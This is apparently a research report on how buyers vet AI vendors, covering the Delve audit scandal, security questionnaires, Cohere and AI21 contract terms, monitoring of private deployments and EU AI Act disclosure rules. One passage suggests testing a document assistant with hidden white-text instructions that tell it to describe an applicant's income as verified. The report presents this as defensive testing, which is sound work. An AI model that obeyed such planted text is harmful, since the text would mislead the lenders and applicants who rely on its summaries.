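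The group consisted of former customers who had compared notes and obtained a leaked internal spreadsheet, according to Corporate Compliance Insights. They said that 493 of the 494 SOC 2 reports they examined were nearly identical, with the same grammatical errors and only the company's name and logo changed.

Delve replied that every compliance platform uses policy templates and that its accusers had misrepresented its use of them. Templates are a fair explanation for some of the similarities. METR, which uses a different platform, Vanta, describes its controls in sentences that would fit almost any company, such as "The company performs background checks on new employees". Similar lists of controls are therefore weak evidence of fraud. Identical test results would be much stronger evidence, because the auditor is supposed to get them by examining each company separately.

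Oliver, in *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam*, wrote that he had not verified the accusations but found them specific enough to take seriously. Delve offered its customers free new audits by independent auditors and free penetration tests. The startup investor Y Combinator, which had backed Delve, cut ties with it, and a class action followed, according to WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker*.

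A false report could also mislead companies that never dealt with Delve. Cohere says it collects SOC 2 reports or equivalents from its suppliers every year, and METR does the same with Amazon Web Services. A vendor could rely on a supplier's false report in good faith and pass the risk on to its customers. IANS warns that companies that relied on flawed certificates may face liability themselves.

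If the accusations are true, confidentiality probably helped keep people from noticing the matching reports until a leak allowed them to be compared. A customer normally sees only its own suppliers' reports and can't show them to anyone else, so it would have had little chance to discover that hundreds of others were the same.

*The Delve Scandal* (2026), an article by the American law firm Jackson Lewis, argues that customers shouldn't treat a SOC 2 report as a formality. The insurer could start by looking up the audit firm and asking for its latest peer review. It could then check that the system description matches the product it is buying, and read the exceptions as well as the auditor's opinion. If it buys from several vendors, it could also compare their reports for copied descriptions and identical test results.

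## What do security questionnaires ask about a model's behaviour?

The standard security questionnaires mostly ask whether a vendor has a process for testing and monitoring its models. A vendor can truthfully answer "yes" without giving any test scores, so buyers who want to know how a model behaves usually have to add their own questions or run their own tests.

### The standard questionnaires

The Cloud Security Alliance, an American non-profit, publishes two of the main questionnaires. The older one, the CAIQ (Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire), began as a list of yes-or-no questions for cloud customers to ask their suppliers (Cloud Security Alliance, 2010). The current version has 283 questions (Cloud Security Alliance, *The CSA Cloud Controls Matrix v4.1*). It accompanies a list of 207 security controls in 17 areas, which the organisation updated in January 2026 (Cloud Security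 Alliance, *Cloud Controls Matrix and CAIQ v4.1*, 2026). None of the 17 areas is specifically about AI models.

The newer one, the AI-CAIQ, is for AI products. The latest version came out in June 2026 and has 320 questions (Bregkou, 2026, *AI Controls Matrix v1.1*). It follows a list of 247 controls that includes the whole cloud list, so about five in six come from ordinary cloud security. Only 13 controls are in the section on model security, and several of those concern theft or tampering, such as checking that nobody has altered a model's weights. Questions about behaviour are therefore a small part of the questionnaire. One sample question in the Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (AI-CAIQ) v1.1* (2026) is "Are audit policies reviewed annually?"

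The other big questionnaire is the SIG (Standardized Information Gathering). Its publisher, Shared Assessments (2023), is a membership organisation founded by large banks, service providers and accounting firms. The SIG covers 21 areas, including AI. Mitratech's *The Standard Information Gathering (SIG) Questionnaire Explained* puts the short version, SIG Lite, at 133 questions and the longer SIG Core at 810. The 2026 edition of Lite has only a few new questions, according to the software company LogicGate (2026).

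The SIG already had its AI section in 2024, when Shared Assessments' *Minor Revisions* (2024) listed corrections to it. Mitratech's *SIG 2026* says the 2026 edition adds links to ISO/IEC 42001 and covers a model's whole life, from data collection to monitoring for bias. Questions based on the ISO standard probably also focus on processes. Outsiders can't easily check this, because a company licence for the SIG costs $7,000 a year, according to Shared Assessments' *SIG EV Questionnaire*.

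Shared Assessments' *Which SIG Should I Use?* (2023) recommends Lite, the short questionnaire, for lower-risk suppliers and Core for those that hold very sensitive data or provide a critical service. This rule could mislead a company that runs a model on its own servers. The vendor never holds the company's data, so the purchase looks low-risk and might get Lite, but the model is just as likely to write something false or biased.

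American universities often use HECVAT, a free questionnaire from EDUCAUSE (an association for technology staff in higher education) and its partners. Version 4, released in 2025, added questions about AI, including some about language models.

Companies that sell risk-management software also write questionnaires. ProcessUnity added an AI section with eight controls in March 2026. One of its questions begins, "Is there a process in place to log all AI model versions". A bank would also want to know what changed between versions and whether the vendor will warn it before switching.

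### What a "yes" leaves out

The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) sets out the controls on which the AI-CAIQ is based. The table shows some that concern a model's behaviour.

| Subject | What the control requires | What a "yes" leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted output | Filtering or blocking it in line with the vendor's policies and the law | What the policies allow and how much still gets through |
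| Hidden instructions | Helping the model tell users' instructions apart from data and system instructions | How often an attack succeeds |
| Bias | Regular evaluation of models and data | Which groups and tasks the vendor tested, and the results |
| Attacks on the model | Assessing the threats to each model and strengthening it against them | Which attacks still work |
| Changes in performance | Continuous monitoring for sudden shifts | How big a shift has to be before anyone acts |
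| Documentation | A process for writing, approving and updating it | Whether it includes safety results |

Models with very different test results can get the same "yes" when a questionnaire asks whether the vendor has tested them. Command A did much better than Command R7B in Cohere's test for racial bias, and Jamba 1.5 Mini did much better in Enkrypt AI's tests after extra safety training than before. A vendor selling any of these four versions could truthfully answer "yes".

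The AI-CAIQ has space for vendors to justify their answers and give evidence. A conscientious vendor could include its scores there, but others could cite a policy instead, which a buyer can prevent by asking for the results. The AI security company GLACIS publishes a questionnaire that could help buyers choose topics. One of its eight categories covers prompt injection, jailbreaking, output filtering and resistance to attacks.

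Under the Cloud Security Alliance guidelines, auditors should look beyond a vendor's yes-or-no answers by picking a sample of models and confirming that each went through adversarial testing and a bias assessment before release. They should also read some of the vendor's model cards and check that the cards are complete, including on limitations. Cohere's card for Command A+ has no section on limitations, so an auditor following the guidelines ought to ask about the omission. But a vendor can fill in the AI-CAIQ without hiring an auditor.

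One advantage of questionnaires over model cards is that every vendor gets the same questions in the same order. GLACIS cites an analysis that found 947 different section titles across documentation for five leading models and 100 model cards on Hugging Face. Information about how to use a model appeared under 97 of them. Questionnaires come closer than most model cards to allowing the heading-by-heading comparison that Mitchell and colleagues wanted.

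### A bank buys a document assistant

Suppose a bank wants an assistant that summarises loan applications, contracts and customer letters for its staff. The vendor hosts the model. The bank lists ten things it needs to know and works out where it could find each answer. In the table, "partly" means that a good document of that type could contain useful evidence, but not enough to settle the question.

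| What the bank needs to know | Model card | SOC 2 report | Questionnaire | Needs its own tests? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How often does it invent facts when summarising our documents? | Partly | No | Partly | Yes |
| Can hidden text in a document change what it does? | Partly | No | Partly | Yes |
| Does it describe customers differently because of their ethnicity or gender? | Partly | No | Partly | Yes |
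| Is it less accurate or more biased in some languages? | Partly | No | Partly | Yes |
| Will it behave differently after an update? | Partly | No | Partly | Yes |
| Does it go along with an employee's mistaken assumption? | Partly | No | Partly | Yes |
| Does it refuse legitimate questions about fraud? | Partly | No | Partly | Yes |
| Can the vendor's other customers get at our documents? | No | Yes | Partly | No |
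| Does the vendor train models on our documents? | Partly | Partly | Yes | No |
| What can it do without an employee's approval? | No | No | Yes | No |

The last three questions concern how the vendor has set up its service, so documents can answer them. The auditor's tests in a SOC 2 report are better evidence than the vendor's own answer that the vendor keeps customers' data separate. For the last question, the bank could ask for the kind of details that AIUC, which sets a standard for AI agents, suggested to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. These include the number and type of financial actions an agent can start and the largest transaction it can make. For an assistant that only reads documents, the number of actions and the largest transaction should both be zero.

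The other seven answers depend on the bank's documents, customers and languages. A model card might report how often the model invents facts on a public benchmark of news articles, but that rate may not hold for loan contracts, which are longer and full of numbers. Cohere published safety results for Command A in nine languages, but those wouldn't help a bank whose customers write in a different language.

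The bank could measure how often the assistant invents facts by having staff check its summaries of 300 old documents against the originals. Even if they found no mistakes, the true error rate could be as high as about 1% at 95% confidence (roughly three divided by the number of documents checked). A bank that summarises 10,000 documents a month could then get up to about 100 bad summaries a month, so it may want a bigger test for the documents that matter most.

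The same 300 documents are useful for other tests:

- For hidden instructions, the bank could add white text to loan applications telling the assistant to describe the applicant's income as verified.
- For bias, it could change only the applicants' names and compare the summaries.
- For languages, it could have the documents translated and count the mistakes again.
- For mistaken assumptions, employees could ask why an applicant missed a payment when the applicant never did.

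The bank should keep the documents and repeat the tests whenever the vendor changes the model. If the new version makes more mistakes, the bank will have its own test results to show the vendor. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* calls for customers to review both their vendors and their own use of AI.

A small credit union may not have the staff to do this much work for one purchase. Buyers like this would benefit most from the vendor's existing test results but have the least bargaining power to get them.

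### How vendors produce their answers

Vendors get similar questions from many customers, so they reuse approved answers. SafeBase, which makes software for trust portals, used activity on more than 800 customers' portals to compile the most common AI questions. In *Download the Top AI Security Questions Now*, SafeBase suggests that vendors prepare answers and add them to their "Knowledge Base". In a guide, SafeBase predicts that buyers will ask about training on customer data, internal AI policies and staff training, and ongoing safety monitoring. Only the questions about monitoring concern what a model does once customers are using it.

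By Bregkou's count, ISO/IEC 42001 fully covers 145 of the 247 controls behind the AI-CAIQ, so a vendor certified to that standard, such as Cohere, should already have records it can reuse for many of the answers.

Stored answers are consistent, and someone who understands the subject may have checked them, but they can stay in use after the product they describe has been replaced. An answer about Command A's safety tests could easily end up in a questionnaire about Command A+, and the buyer might not notice unless it asked which model the answer was about.

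Software can also draft new answers. Aguardic offers a free tool that takes a questionnaire, a list of the relevant frameworks and a one- or two-sentence description of the product, and returns a Word draft in 20 to 60 seconds. The draft includes a confidence rating for each answer and a description of the evidence. This is handy for a small company, but a product description that short can't show how often a model invents facts, so a careful vendor would have its engineers correct the draft before sending it.

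The buyer has to decide which answers are good enough. Vendors can upload a completed SIG spreadsheet to ServiceNow's risk-management software, but ServiceNow's *Using the SIG questionnaire for a risk assessment* warns buyers that the templates don't come with correct answers. A bank, for example, has to decide whether "we test for bias every year" is acceptable for a model that the vendor updates every three months.

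A vendor's answers usually aren't binding unless the contract makes them so. Buyers can at least keep a fixed record of them, since the 2026 SIG lets users lock a completed questionnaire, according to Shared Assessments' *Coming Soon*.

### The public registry of answers

Some completed questionnaires are public. The Cloud Security Alliance runs the STAR Registry, a website where vendors can post theirs. Anyone can search it for a vendor such as Cohere or AI21 without signing an NDA.

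The Cloud Security Alliance's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI* describes the registry's two main levels for AI products. At Level 1, a vendor posts its own AI-CAIQ answers without an audit. Level 2 requires an independent assessment, which can build on an ISO/IEC 27001, ISO/IEC 42001 or SOC 2 audit.

A listing in the STAR registry doesn't necessarily include answers about AI. C3 AI, which sells AI applications to large businesses, joined in November 2025 with the general cloud questionnaire, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *C3 AI* (2025). The Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for AI Hub* (2025) shows that AI Hub joined the same day with answers to the AI version. AI Hub is part of an insurance software platform and helps with claims and billing, so an insurer could read its answers before contacting the vendor.

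Vendors at Level 1 can also have software check their answers. Knowles (2025) reported in *Cloud Security Alliance launches Valid-AI-ted tool for STAR checks* that the tool uses a language model to judge the quality of self-assessments. A vendor whose answers pass gets a badge. A vendor could therefore earn a badge with answers that were both written and checked by software, without anyone testing its product.

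Since July 2026, vendors on the registry have also been able to show that their AI agents hold AIUC-1 certification, which involves a third-party assessment (Lagonsin, 2026, *Cloud Security Alliance adds AIUC-1 to STAR Registry*). This may be better evidence about behaviour than a self-assessment, but Bregkou found that the standard's second-quarter 2026 version lacked some of the Cloud Security Alliance's AI controls, including the one on hidden instructions. The bank would want to know whether the assessors had tried attacks that use hidden instructions.

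Public answers are easier to check than private ones. A researcher can compare them with a model card, and a former employee can spot a false one. Salesforce lists a completed SIG Lite for its messaging product Slack but marks it confidential. The latest version in Salesforce's *[Confidential] SIG Lite* (2021) dates from August 2021, so it can't cover AI features Slack has added since.

AI21's answers to the OECD are also public, though they aren't part of a security review. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework v2.0* includes tick-box questions, including one on whether a company sets extra safety measures for dangerous capabilities such as help with biological weapons. The format gives vendors less room for vague answers, but a tick doesn't show whether the measures work.

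### Do good answers predict fewer problems?

Nobody seems to have shown that vendors with better questionnaire answers have fewer breaches or safer models. A convincing study would need to compare many vendors' answers with what later went wrong. Such a study would be difficult because most answers are confidential, and a failure such as a biased summary may never become known outside the company that received it. The STAR Registry could supply the answers, but vendors choose whether to join, so those with something to hide may be missing.

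Yes-or-no answers may not predict much. Cripps, a British law firm, made this argument about AIME, a self-assessment tool for companies that use AI. It pointed out that a company with an excellent record of its AI systems and a company with an incoherent one could both pass the question about having a record. The vendor also has an interest in saying yes. The transparency index's researchers rejected AI21's claim about its test prompts after following the links AI21 provided, but few buyers have time to check the answers to 320 questions that way.

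A "no" is usually more informative than a "yes", since a vendor has little reason to invent a weakness. If a bank learns that a vendor has never tested its model for hidden instructions, it knows where to start its own tests. Questionnaires may also improve vendors' behaviour, because a company that repeatedly has to admit it doesn't test for bias may decide to start.

Testing models directly reduces the need to rely on a vendor's word. The Cloud Security Alliance (2025) described one public attempt, RiskRubric.ai, which launched with grades from A to F for more than 40 models. Each model faced over 1,000 prompts testing its reliability and more than 200 attacks, and the graders also reviewed its model card. A bank could use the grades to narrow its choices before testing the remaining models on its own loan applications.

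## What do contracts promise customers, and what do they keep confidential?

In their published contracts, Cohere and AI21 make firmer promises about data and copyright than about safety. They don't promise that a model will meet any level of safety, or that they will tell customers when they discover a new kind of harmful behaviour. They also limit what customers may test and publish. Large customers often negotiate changes to these standard terms, but the negotiated versions are usually confidential.

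### The standard terms

A company that uses Cohere's models on Cohere's own platform accepts Cohere's *Commercial SaaS Agreement* (2025) unless it negotiates other terms. Companies that get the models through a cloud provider's marketplace accept different terms, which Cohere (2026) last updated in July. AI21 Labs' customers accept its *AI21 Models Terms of Service* (2024). Since AI21 no longer sells its models as standalone products, these terms probably matter mostly to existing customers.

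| Subject | Cohere's own platform | Cohere through a marketplace | AI21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on customer data | Yes, unless the customer opts out | No | No, unless agreed in writing |
| Accuracy of output | No promise | No promise | No promise |
| Copyright claims over output | Cohere pays, with exceptions | Cohere pays, with exceptions | AI21 pays, with exceptions |
| Limit on most other claims | 12 months' fees | 6 months' fees or $500, whichever is more | 6 months' fees |
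| Vendor must report security incidents | No clause | No clause | No clause |
| Customer may audit the vendor | No clause | No clause | No clause |
| Vendor must announce model changes | No | No | No |
| Minimum level of model safety | No clause | No clause | No clause |
| Vendor must report new harmful behaviour | No clause | No clause | No clause |

### Customer data

Cohere's platform agreement gives it broad rights over what customers submit. Cohere may use the data to improve its products and share it with third parties, which may use it for their own purposes if their terms allow this. Cohere doesn't promise that it has read those terms. When a customer leaves, Cohere doesn't have to delete data it received for these uses.

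Cohere's *Enterprise Data Commitments*, a web page from December 2025, is more reassuring. Paying customers can turn off training on their data at any time, and Cohere normally deletes logged prompts and answers after 30 days. But Cohere doesn't say on the page whether opting out also stops the company from sharing data with third parties. The platform agreement replaces any earlier statements by either side, so a customer that depends on the opt-out should get it written into the contract.

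These commitments don't cover people who try the platform with a free key. Cohere's general *Terms of Use* (2022) apply to them instead, so a bank shouldn't use real loan applications in a free trial.

AI21 Labs' contract bars it from training its models on a customer's content unless the customer agrees in writing, but allows it to use anonymised content to improve its technology in other ways. Google Cloud's service terms also limit training, under a "Training Restriction" cited in *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*.

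Cohere's platform agreement also forbids customers from submitting personal information, apart from their own staff's business contact details, unless Cohere signs a separate agreement. So under the standard terms, an insurer couldn't upload claims files that contain names. AI21's ban is narrower but includes health data, payment card data and the private financial information that US banks hold about their customers.

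The separate agreement is usually a data processing agreement. Cohere says its version includes a description of its security measures, the EU's standard clauses for sending data abroad, and a promise to tell customers promptly if a government asks for their data. Cohere shares it only under NDA, but Mistral AI's *Data Processing Addendum* (2026) is public, which suggests that vendors don't need to keep such documents confidential.

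#### Health data

American hospitals and health insurers generally need another contract, called a business associate agreement, before a vendor can handle patients' data for them. Cohere may sign one when it develops a custom model for a customer, but the agreement doesn't cover its hosted services. AI21 offers one on request.

Cohere also sells Model Vault Encrypted, a hosted service that processes data inside protected hardware. Cohere's *Compliance* documentation says that neither Cohere nor the cloud provider can read the data, and that this helps protect health information. Customers can get cryptographic proof of which software is handling their data. But on one of the two supported processor types, an outside auditor can't verify the proof afterwards.

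A health insurer should still ask whether Cohere will sign a business associate agreement for this product. The proof covers only who can read a patient's file, not whether the model summarises it correctly.

### Bad output and who pays for it

Cohere disclaims any promise that its models' output is accurate or that a customer can rely on it "for any purpose whatsoever". AI21 Labs makes one relevant promise, that its service will substantially match its documentation. If the service doesn't, AI21 will correct the problem, and the customer can't claim anything else.

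A customer might be able to enforce this promise if AI21's documentation gave a bias score and the model scored much worse. But AI21 gives no such score for Jamba and warns that the models are biased, so a biased summary would match the documentation. AI21 separately disclaims the quality of output. Promises like this give vendors a reason to keep safety figures out of their documentation, since customers might be able to enforce them.

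Copyright is the main exception. Cohere and AI21 both offer an indemnity, which is a promise to cover a customer's costs if someone sues it claiming that the output infringes copyright. Cohere's indemnity doesn't apply if the customer has fine-tuned the model or pays its bills late, and AI21's doesn't apply if the customer's own input caused the problem. AI21's limit on liability seems to apply to its indemnity, but Cohere's doesn't.

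Neither company offers the same protection for discrimination, defamation or invented facts. AI21 Labs instead requires customers to cover its losses from any claim arising from their use of the service. If a claimant sued AI21 over a slanted summary, the insurer would have to pay for AI21's defence.

Suppose the insurer pays $20,000 a month and, after a year, biased summaries cost it $2 million in settlements. It could recover at most $240,000 under Cohere's platform agreement, or $120,000 under Cohere's marketplace terms or AI21's contract. It might recover nothing, because all three contracts exclude indirect losses and none promises unbiased output. For pilots, AI21 accepts no liability, or at most $10 where the law doesn't allow a full exclusion.

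The contracts also limit how customers may use the output. AI21 forbids customers to rely on output alone for decisions that significantly affect a person. An employee who refused a claim after reading only the model's summary could therefore put the insurer in breach. Cohere's *Usage Policy*, from November 2024, bans automated decisions about individuals in areas such as insurance and employment, but allows back-office uses such as summarising documents. The policy doesn't directly address an employee who approves whatever the summary suggests.

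### Security incidents, audits and model changes

Cohere requires customers to give prompt notice of unauthorised use of its platform, and AI21 requires them to give immediate notice of any security breach. The standard contracts don't place the same duty on the vendors.

A data processing agreement probably fills part of this gap. Under EU law, a company that processes personal data for another must report breaches of that data and allow audits of its data handling. But these rules wouldn't require a vendor to report that its model had started describing some claimants as evasive, because that isn't a data breach.

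AI21's one firm promise about information security is to protect customers' content in line with its ISO 27001 certification. It makes no similar promise based on ISO/IEC 42001.

The audit rights in the standard contracts belong to the vendors. Cohere can ask for free access to an application a customer built to check that it follows the rules. AI21 Labs can audit how customers use its service, including through remote access to their systems.

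Cohere can change its API and documentation without notice, and customers pay for any changes this requires in their own software. On cloud marketplaces, it only has to support the two most recent updates of a product. AI21 can change features without notice, but it can't remove important functions that a customer has ordered unless the change is an improvement. A bank that had tested its document assistant could end up using a different model without knowing it needed to repeat the tests.

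Advance notice wouldn't be hard to give. Cohere already gives marketplace customers 30 days' notice when it changes the contract.

Cohere's customers can leave its platform at any time if they dislike a change. AI21's customers have no general right to leave early, and their fees are non-refundable. An AI21 customer that discovered halfway through the year that a model was biased would have to show that AI21 had broken the contract, which is difficult when AI21 hasn't promised an unbiased model.

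#### Answers given before the sale

Cohere's and AI21's contracts make it harder for customers to enforce the vendors' answers to a security questionnaire. Cohere's agreements replace all earlier statements on the same subject. AI21's contract is more explicit, because each side confirms that it isn't relying on any statement outside the contract.

Suppose a vendor tells a bank in a questionnaire that it tests for bias every three months, and the bank later learns that the vendor never did. Some courts make exceptions for fraud, but the bank would have a much stronger case if it had attached the answers to the contract. It would need to do this before signing, while it can still refuse to buy.

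### When a customer finds a flaw

If the bank tests whether hidden text in a loan application can mislead its document assistant, the test itself could break the AI provider's rules. Cohere's usage policy, for example, bans attempts to get around its restrictions through jailbreaking or prompt injection (attacks that use hidden instructions). Cohere can authorise exceptions for research, and it has a separate disclosure policy for people who look for security flaws.

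Cohere's platform agreement goes further and forbids customers from using the service for benchmarking or for "monitoring its availability, performance or functionality". Read literally, this would stop the bank from checking every month whether the assistant still summarised the same 300 documents correctly.

Cohere probably doesn't intend this. In its safety framework, it offers to help customers run their own tests, and its marketplace terms make customers solely responsible for checking that output is accurate and suitable. The clause seems to be aimed at competitors. The bank should still get written permission for its tests, because a later dispute might depend on the contract's wording.

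AI21 similarly advises customers to test output carefully but bans stress tests, penetration tests, vulnerability scanning and competitive benchmarking. The equivalent clause in AI21 Labs' earlier *AI21 Studio Terms of Service* (2023) didn't mention competitive benchmarking.

#### Publishing the result

AI21's customers need written approval to publish test results or any other data on how its technology performs. They own the output, but the bank would still need approval to publish how often the model writes false summaries.

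Cohere's contracts don't specifically ban publishing test results, but their confidentiality clauses are broad. The clause in the platform agreement covers any Cohere information that a customer learns because of the contract. Under the marketplace terms, Cohere's products are themselves confidential. The bank could discuss the flaw with its lawyers, and could disclose it if a law or court required it, but the contracts make no exception for warning other customers or the public.

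It is unclear whether a flaw the bank finds in its own tests counts as Cohere's information. The bank could argue that it produced the results itself, and Cohere could reply that they describe a confidential product. Most banks would have little to gain from litigating the question.

Other developers use similar clauses. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* cover anything a party would reasonably understand to be confidential, and the recipient may share it only with employees, agents and advisers who need to know it.

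The possible penalties differ a lot between the contracts:

- **Cohere's own platform.** The limit of 12 months' fees applies to both sides, so the bank would know the most it could owe.
- **Cohere through a marketplace.** The limit protects only Cohere.
- **AI21.** The limit protects only AI21. A customer that breaks the rule on publishing results also loses its protection against claims for lost profits and damage to AI21's reputation.

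Under AI21's terms, the bank could therefore owe far more for publishing an accurate report of a flaw than AI21 could owe the bank for the flaw.

#### Telling the vendor

The safe course for a customer who finds a flaw is to report it privately. Cohere asks customers to tell its safety team immediately about any violation of its usage policy, including violations in a model's output. On its own platform, users can also click a thumbs-down button.

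The contracts specify little about what happens after a customer reports a flaw. If the report counts as feedback, Cohere may use it, publish it or ignore it. It doesn't have to reply, fix the flaw by a certain date or tell other customers. Feedback about AI21's service becomes AI21's property. Several banks could report the same flaw without learning of each other's reports.

Open weights offer a way around these limits. The Apache 2.0 licence for Command A+ doesn't restrict testing or publishing, though it provides no warranty. If the bank found the flaw on Cohere's platform, someone could try to reproduce it on the downloaded model and publish the result. Ideally, that person would not have seen any of Cohere's confidential material, because the platform agreement exempts information developed independently by people who haven't seen it. The result might not match exactly, since a hosted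 service can have extra filters.

Cohere's older research models have more restrictive terms. For example, the *C4AI Acceptable Use Policy* bans generating synthetic data for commercial purposes, including for benchmarking models derived from the research models.

### Who watches a private deployment?

Cohere logs prompts and answers on its own platform and checks them for misuse. Its staff may read anything the system flags. They can also use flagged examples, with the customer's name removed, to test how well Cohere's models detect safety problems.

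Cohere says it has no access to customers' data or computing environments in private deployments. It may receive some usage figures, such as how often people use the model, but it can't tell from these whether someone asked for malware.

| How the customer runs the model | Can Cohere see prompts and answers? | Who can detect misuse? |
|---|---|---|
| Cohere's own platform | Yes, usually for 30 days | Cohere and the customer |
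| Cohere's platform with zero data retention | Cohere doesn't log them | Mainly the customer |
| Model Vault Encrypted | No | The customer |
| Cloud marketplace | Only if the customer shares them to get support | The customer and possibly the cloud provider |
| Private deployment | No | The customer |
| Downloaded open weights | No | Whoever runs the model |

Cohere says it can't monitor for misuse in the same way under zero data retention, so it offers this option only to enterprise customers who make additional commitments about how they will use the service. It doesn't publish those commitments.

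Cohere's usage policy still applies to private deployments, and customers have to make sure that their applications' users follow similar rules. An insurer with a private deployment, for example, has to decide which prompts to log, who may read them and what should trigger an investigation. Its security team may be good at spotting stolen passwords but have no experience recognising biased summaries.

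AI21 also leaves much of the checking to its customers. AI21 Labs' older *Usage Guidelines* allowed customers to build a bot for a seven-person Slack channel, but allowed a Twitter bot only if a person checked every tweet before it went out. The rule was clear, but AI21 would have had trouble enforcing it on a customer's own servers.

The market research firm Sacra estimates in *Cohere Earns 85% From Private Deployments* that these deployments bring in about 85% of Cohere's revenue. Revenue isn't the same as use, but if the estimate is roughly right, Cohere can't observe most of what its paying customers do with its models.

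Cohere's framework rates the likelihood of malware as "low", but the evidence for that rating is weaker in private deployments, where Cohere can't check employers' controls or count how often they fail. Customers also have a reason not to report misuse. An insurer that reports an employee for using the model to write malware is admitting a violation of the usage policy, and Cohere may suspend its access as a result. A lack of reports could mean that misuse is rare, that nobody noticed it, or that customers dealt with it quietly.

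There are good reasons to accept this trade-off. Medical and financial records are safer when fewer companies can read them, and many customers wouldn't buy a model that sent their files to its developer. A customer could still share some information, such as the number of harmful answers it found and the type of harm, without revealing its documents. The standard terms include no request for such summaries.

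### What customers can negotiate

Some of these terms are also common outside AI. ConductAtlas' *Exclusion of consequential and indirect damages* reports that 292 of the 352 platforms it tracks (83%) exclude such damages in their terms. The count comes from an automated tracker and covers many kinds of platforms, so it is only a rough guide to AI vendors. It is hard to find good figures on how many AI vendors promise a level of safety or allow customers to publish test results.

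A large bank can ask for better terms, and financial law requires some of them. For an AI model, it might ask for:

- notice within a few days when the vendor confirms a serious new harmful behaviour
- notice before a model changes, with the old version available until the bank has repeated its tests
- permission to run its own tests, including attacks with hidden instructions
- permission to share serious flaws with regulators and other affected customers
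- the vendor's questionnaire answers as part of the contract.

The bank also has to put these changes in the right place. Under Cohere's marketplace terms, an order form signed by both sides overrides the standard terms. AI21's standard terms generally override the order unless the order expressly says otherwise, so a safety clause added to an AI21 order could fail without such a statement.

Some of Cohere's and AI21's customers may already have such clauses. A vendor would have little reason to advertise them, because other customers would then ask for the same terms.

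## What can regulators see?

Regulators can demand much more information from AI vendors than the public can see, but there is no public sign that any regulator has asked Cohere or AI21 for safety test results. The information regulators receive usually stays confidential, so some laws create a second private channel alongside the one between vendors and customers. Many of the strictest rules also don't apply to these two vendors, because of size thresholds and an exemption for open models.

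### Three audiences under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models, which include Cohere's and AI21's language models. The European Commission's *Article 53* requires developers to prepare information for the AI Office (the part of the Commission that supervises these models), for businesses that build the models into their own AI systems, and for the public.

The table combines the article with two detailed lists, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XI* for the AI Office and the European Commission's *Annex XII* for businesses.

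| Information | AI Office, on request | Businesses building on the model | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended tasks, usage policy, release date, licence | Yes | Yes | No duty |
| Architecture and number of parameters | Yes | Yes | No duty |
| What a business needs to integrate the model | Yes | Yes | No duty |
| Training data | Yes, including its size and how the developer looked for bias | Yes, in less detail | A summary on an official template |
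| Training methods and main design choices | Yes | No | No duty |
| Computing power and energy | Yes | No | No duty |
| Detailed safety and ability test results | Only for models with systemic risk | No | No duty |
| Red teaming | Only for models with systemic risk | No | No duty |

A model has systemic risk if it is advanced enough to cause serious harm across the EU. The EU AI Act presumes this when training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

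An insurer that builds its own claims tool on a vendor's model is entitled to the documents in the third column. If it buys a finished tool, they go to the company that made the tool. Neither company is entitled to a bias score, because test results aren't on the list. The insurer could argue that it needs one anyway, since Article 53 requires documents that give businesses a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations. But vendors may protect trade secrets, and a general warning that the model is biased, like AI21's, might be enough.

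The AI Office's rights are also unclear for models without systemic risk. Article 53 requires every model's technical documentation to include the results of its evaluation, but Annex XI requires a detailed account only for models with systemic risk. The vendor of any other model could perhaps comply by providing a few scores for coding and mathematics. The AI Office must keep whatever it receives confidential.

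### The exemption for open models

Developers don't have to prepare documents for the AI Office or for businesses if they release a model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights, architecture and instructions for use. The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk, and developers who qualify for it must still publish a training summary and have a copyright policy.

Command A+ probably qualifies because of its Apache 2.0 licence. Command A doesn't, since its licence forbids commercial use. Developers also have until 2 August 2027 to make models comply if they put them on the EU market before 2 August 2025. The table shows how these rules apply to four models, assuming each is available in the EU.

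| Model | Release | Documents for the AI Office and businesses | Public training summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command A | March 2025 | Due by August 2027 | Due by August 2027 |
| Command A+ | May 2026 | Not required, unless it has systemic risk | Required |
| Jamba 1.7 | July 2025 | Due by August 2027, unless its licence qualifies | Due by August 2027 |
| Jamba2 | January 2026 | Required, unless its licence qualifies | Required |

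The exemption makes some sense, because anyone can download an open model and test it. But published weights don't reveal how the developer trained the model or what it found in its own tests. Cohere published no safety results for Command A+, and it may not have to give the AI Office technical documentation for the model either.

Outsiders cannot easily tell whether Command A+ has systemic risk. A common rule of thumb estimates training operations as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. By this rule, a model the size of Command A, with 111 billion parameters, would reach the EU threshold after about 15 trillion tokens. Cohere's *Public Summary of Training Content for Command A+* (2026) uses the official template, which has only three bands for the amount of text, and the highest covers anything above 10 trillion tokens.

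### What the public gets

The training summary is the only one of these documents that developers must publish. Its main purpose is to help people such as authors and publishers find out whether a developer used their work, so the template has no space for safety results.

Cohere dated the first version of its summary 31 July 2026, two days before the Commission could start enforcing the rule and ten weeks after Cohere put Command A+ on the EU market. The summary lists one large public dataset, Common Crawl, which is a collection of web pages. The template also calls for the most relevant domain names that the developer's crawlers visited. Cohere answered with types of content, such as "educational" and "government", and named no websites.

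The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that no developer named the specific websites it crawled. It also reports that the summaries were very hard to find and that most developers who cited Common Crawl didn't specify which version they had used.

The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* grades each summary from A+ to F. Cohere's Command A+ got a C for both transparency and usefulness. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly got a D+ for usefulness, while Pleias, a small French developer, got an A+ for both. The researchers couldn't find summaries for three other Cohere models that they think need one, including North Mini Code. They don't list any AI21 models as having a summary or as missing one, so their work provides no evidence about AI21.

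### The Code of Practice

Developers can show that they comply with the Act by following a voluntary code that the European Commission published in July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists Cohere, Aleph Alpha, Amazon, IBM and Writer as signatories, but not AI21.

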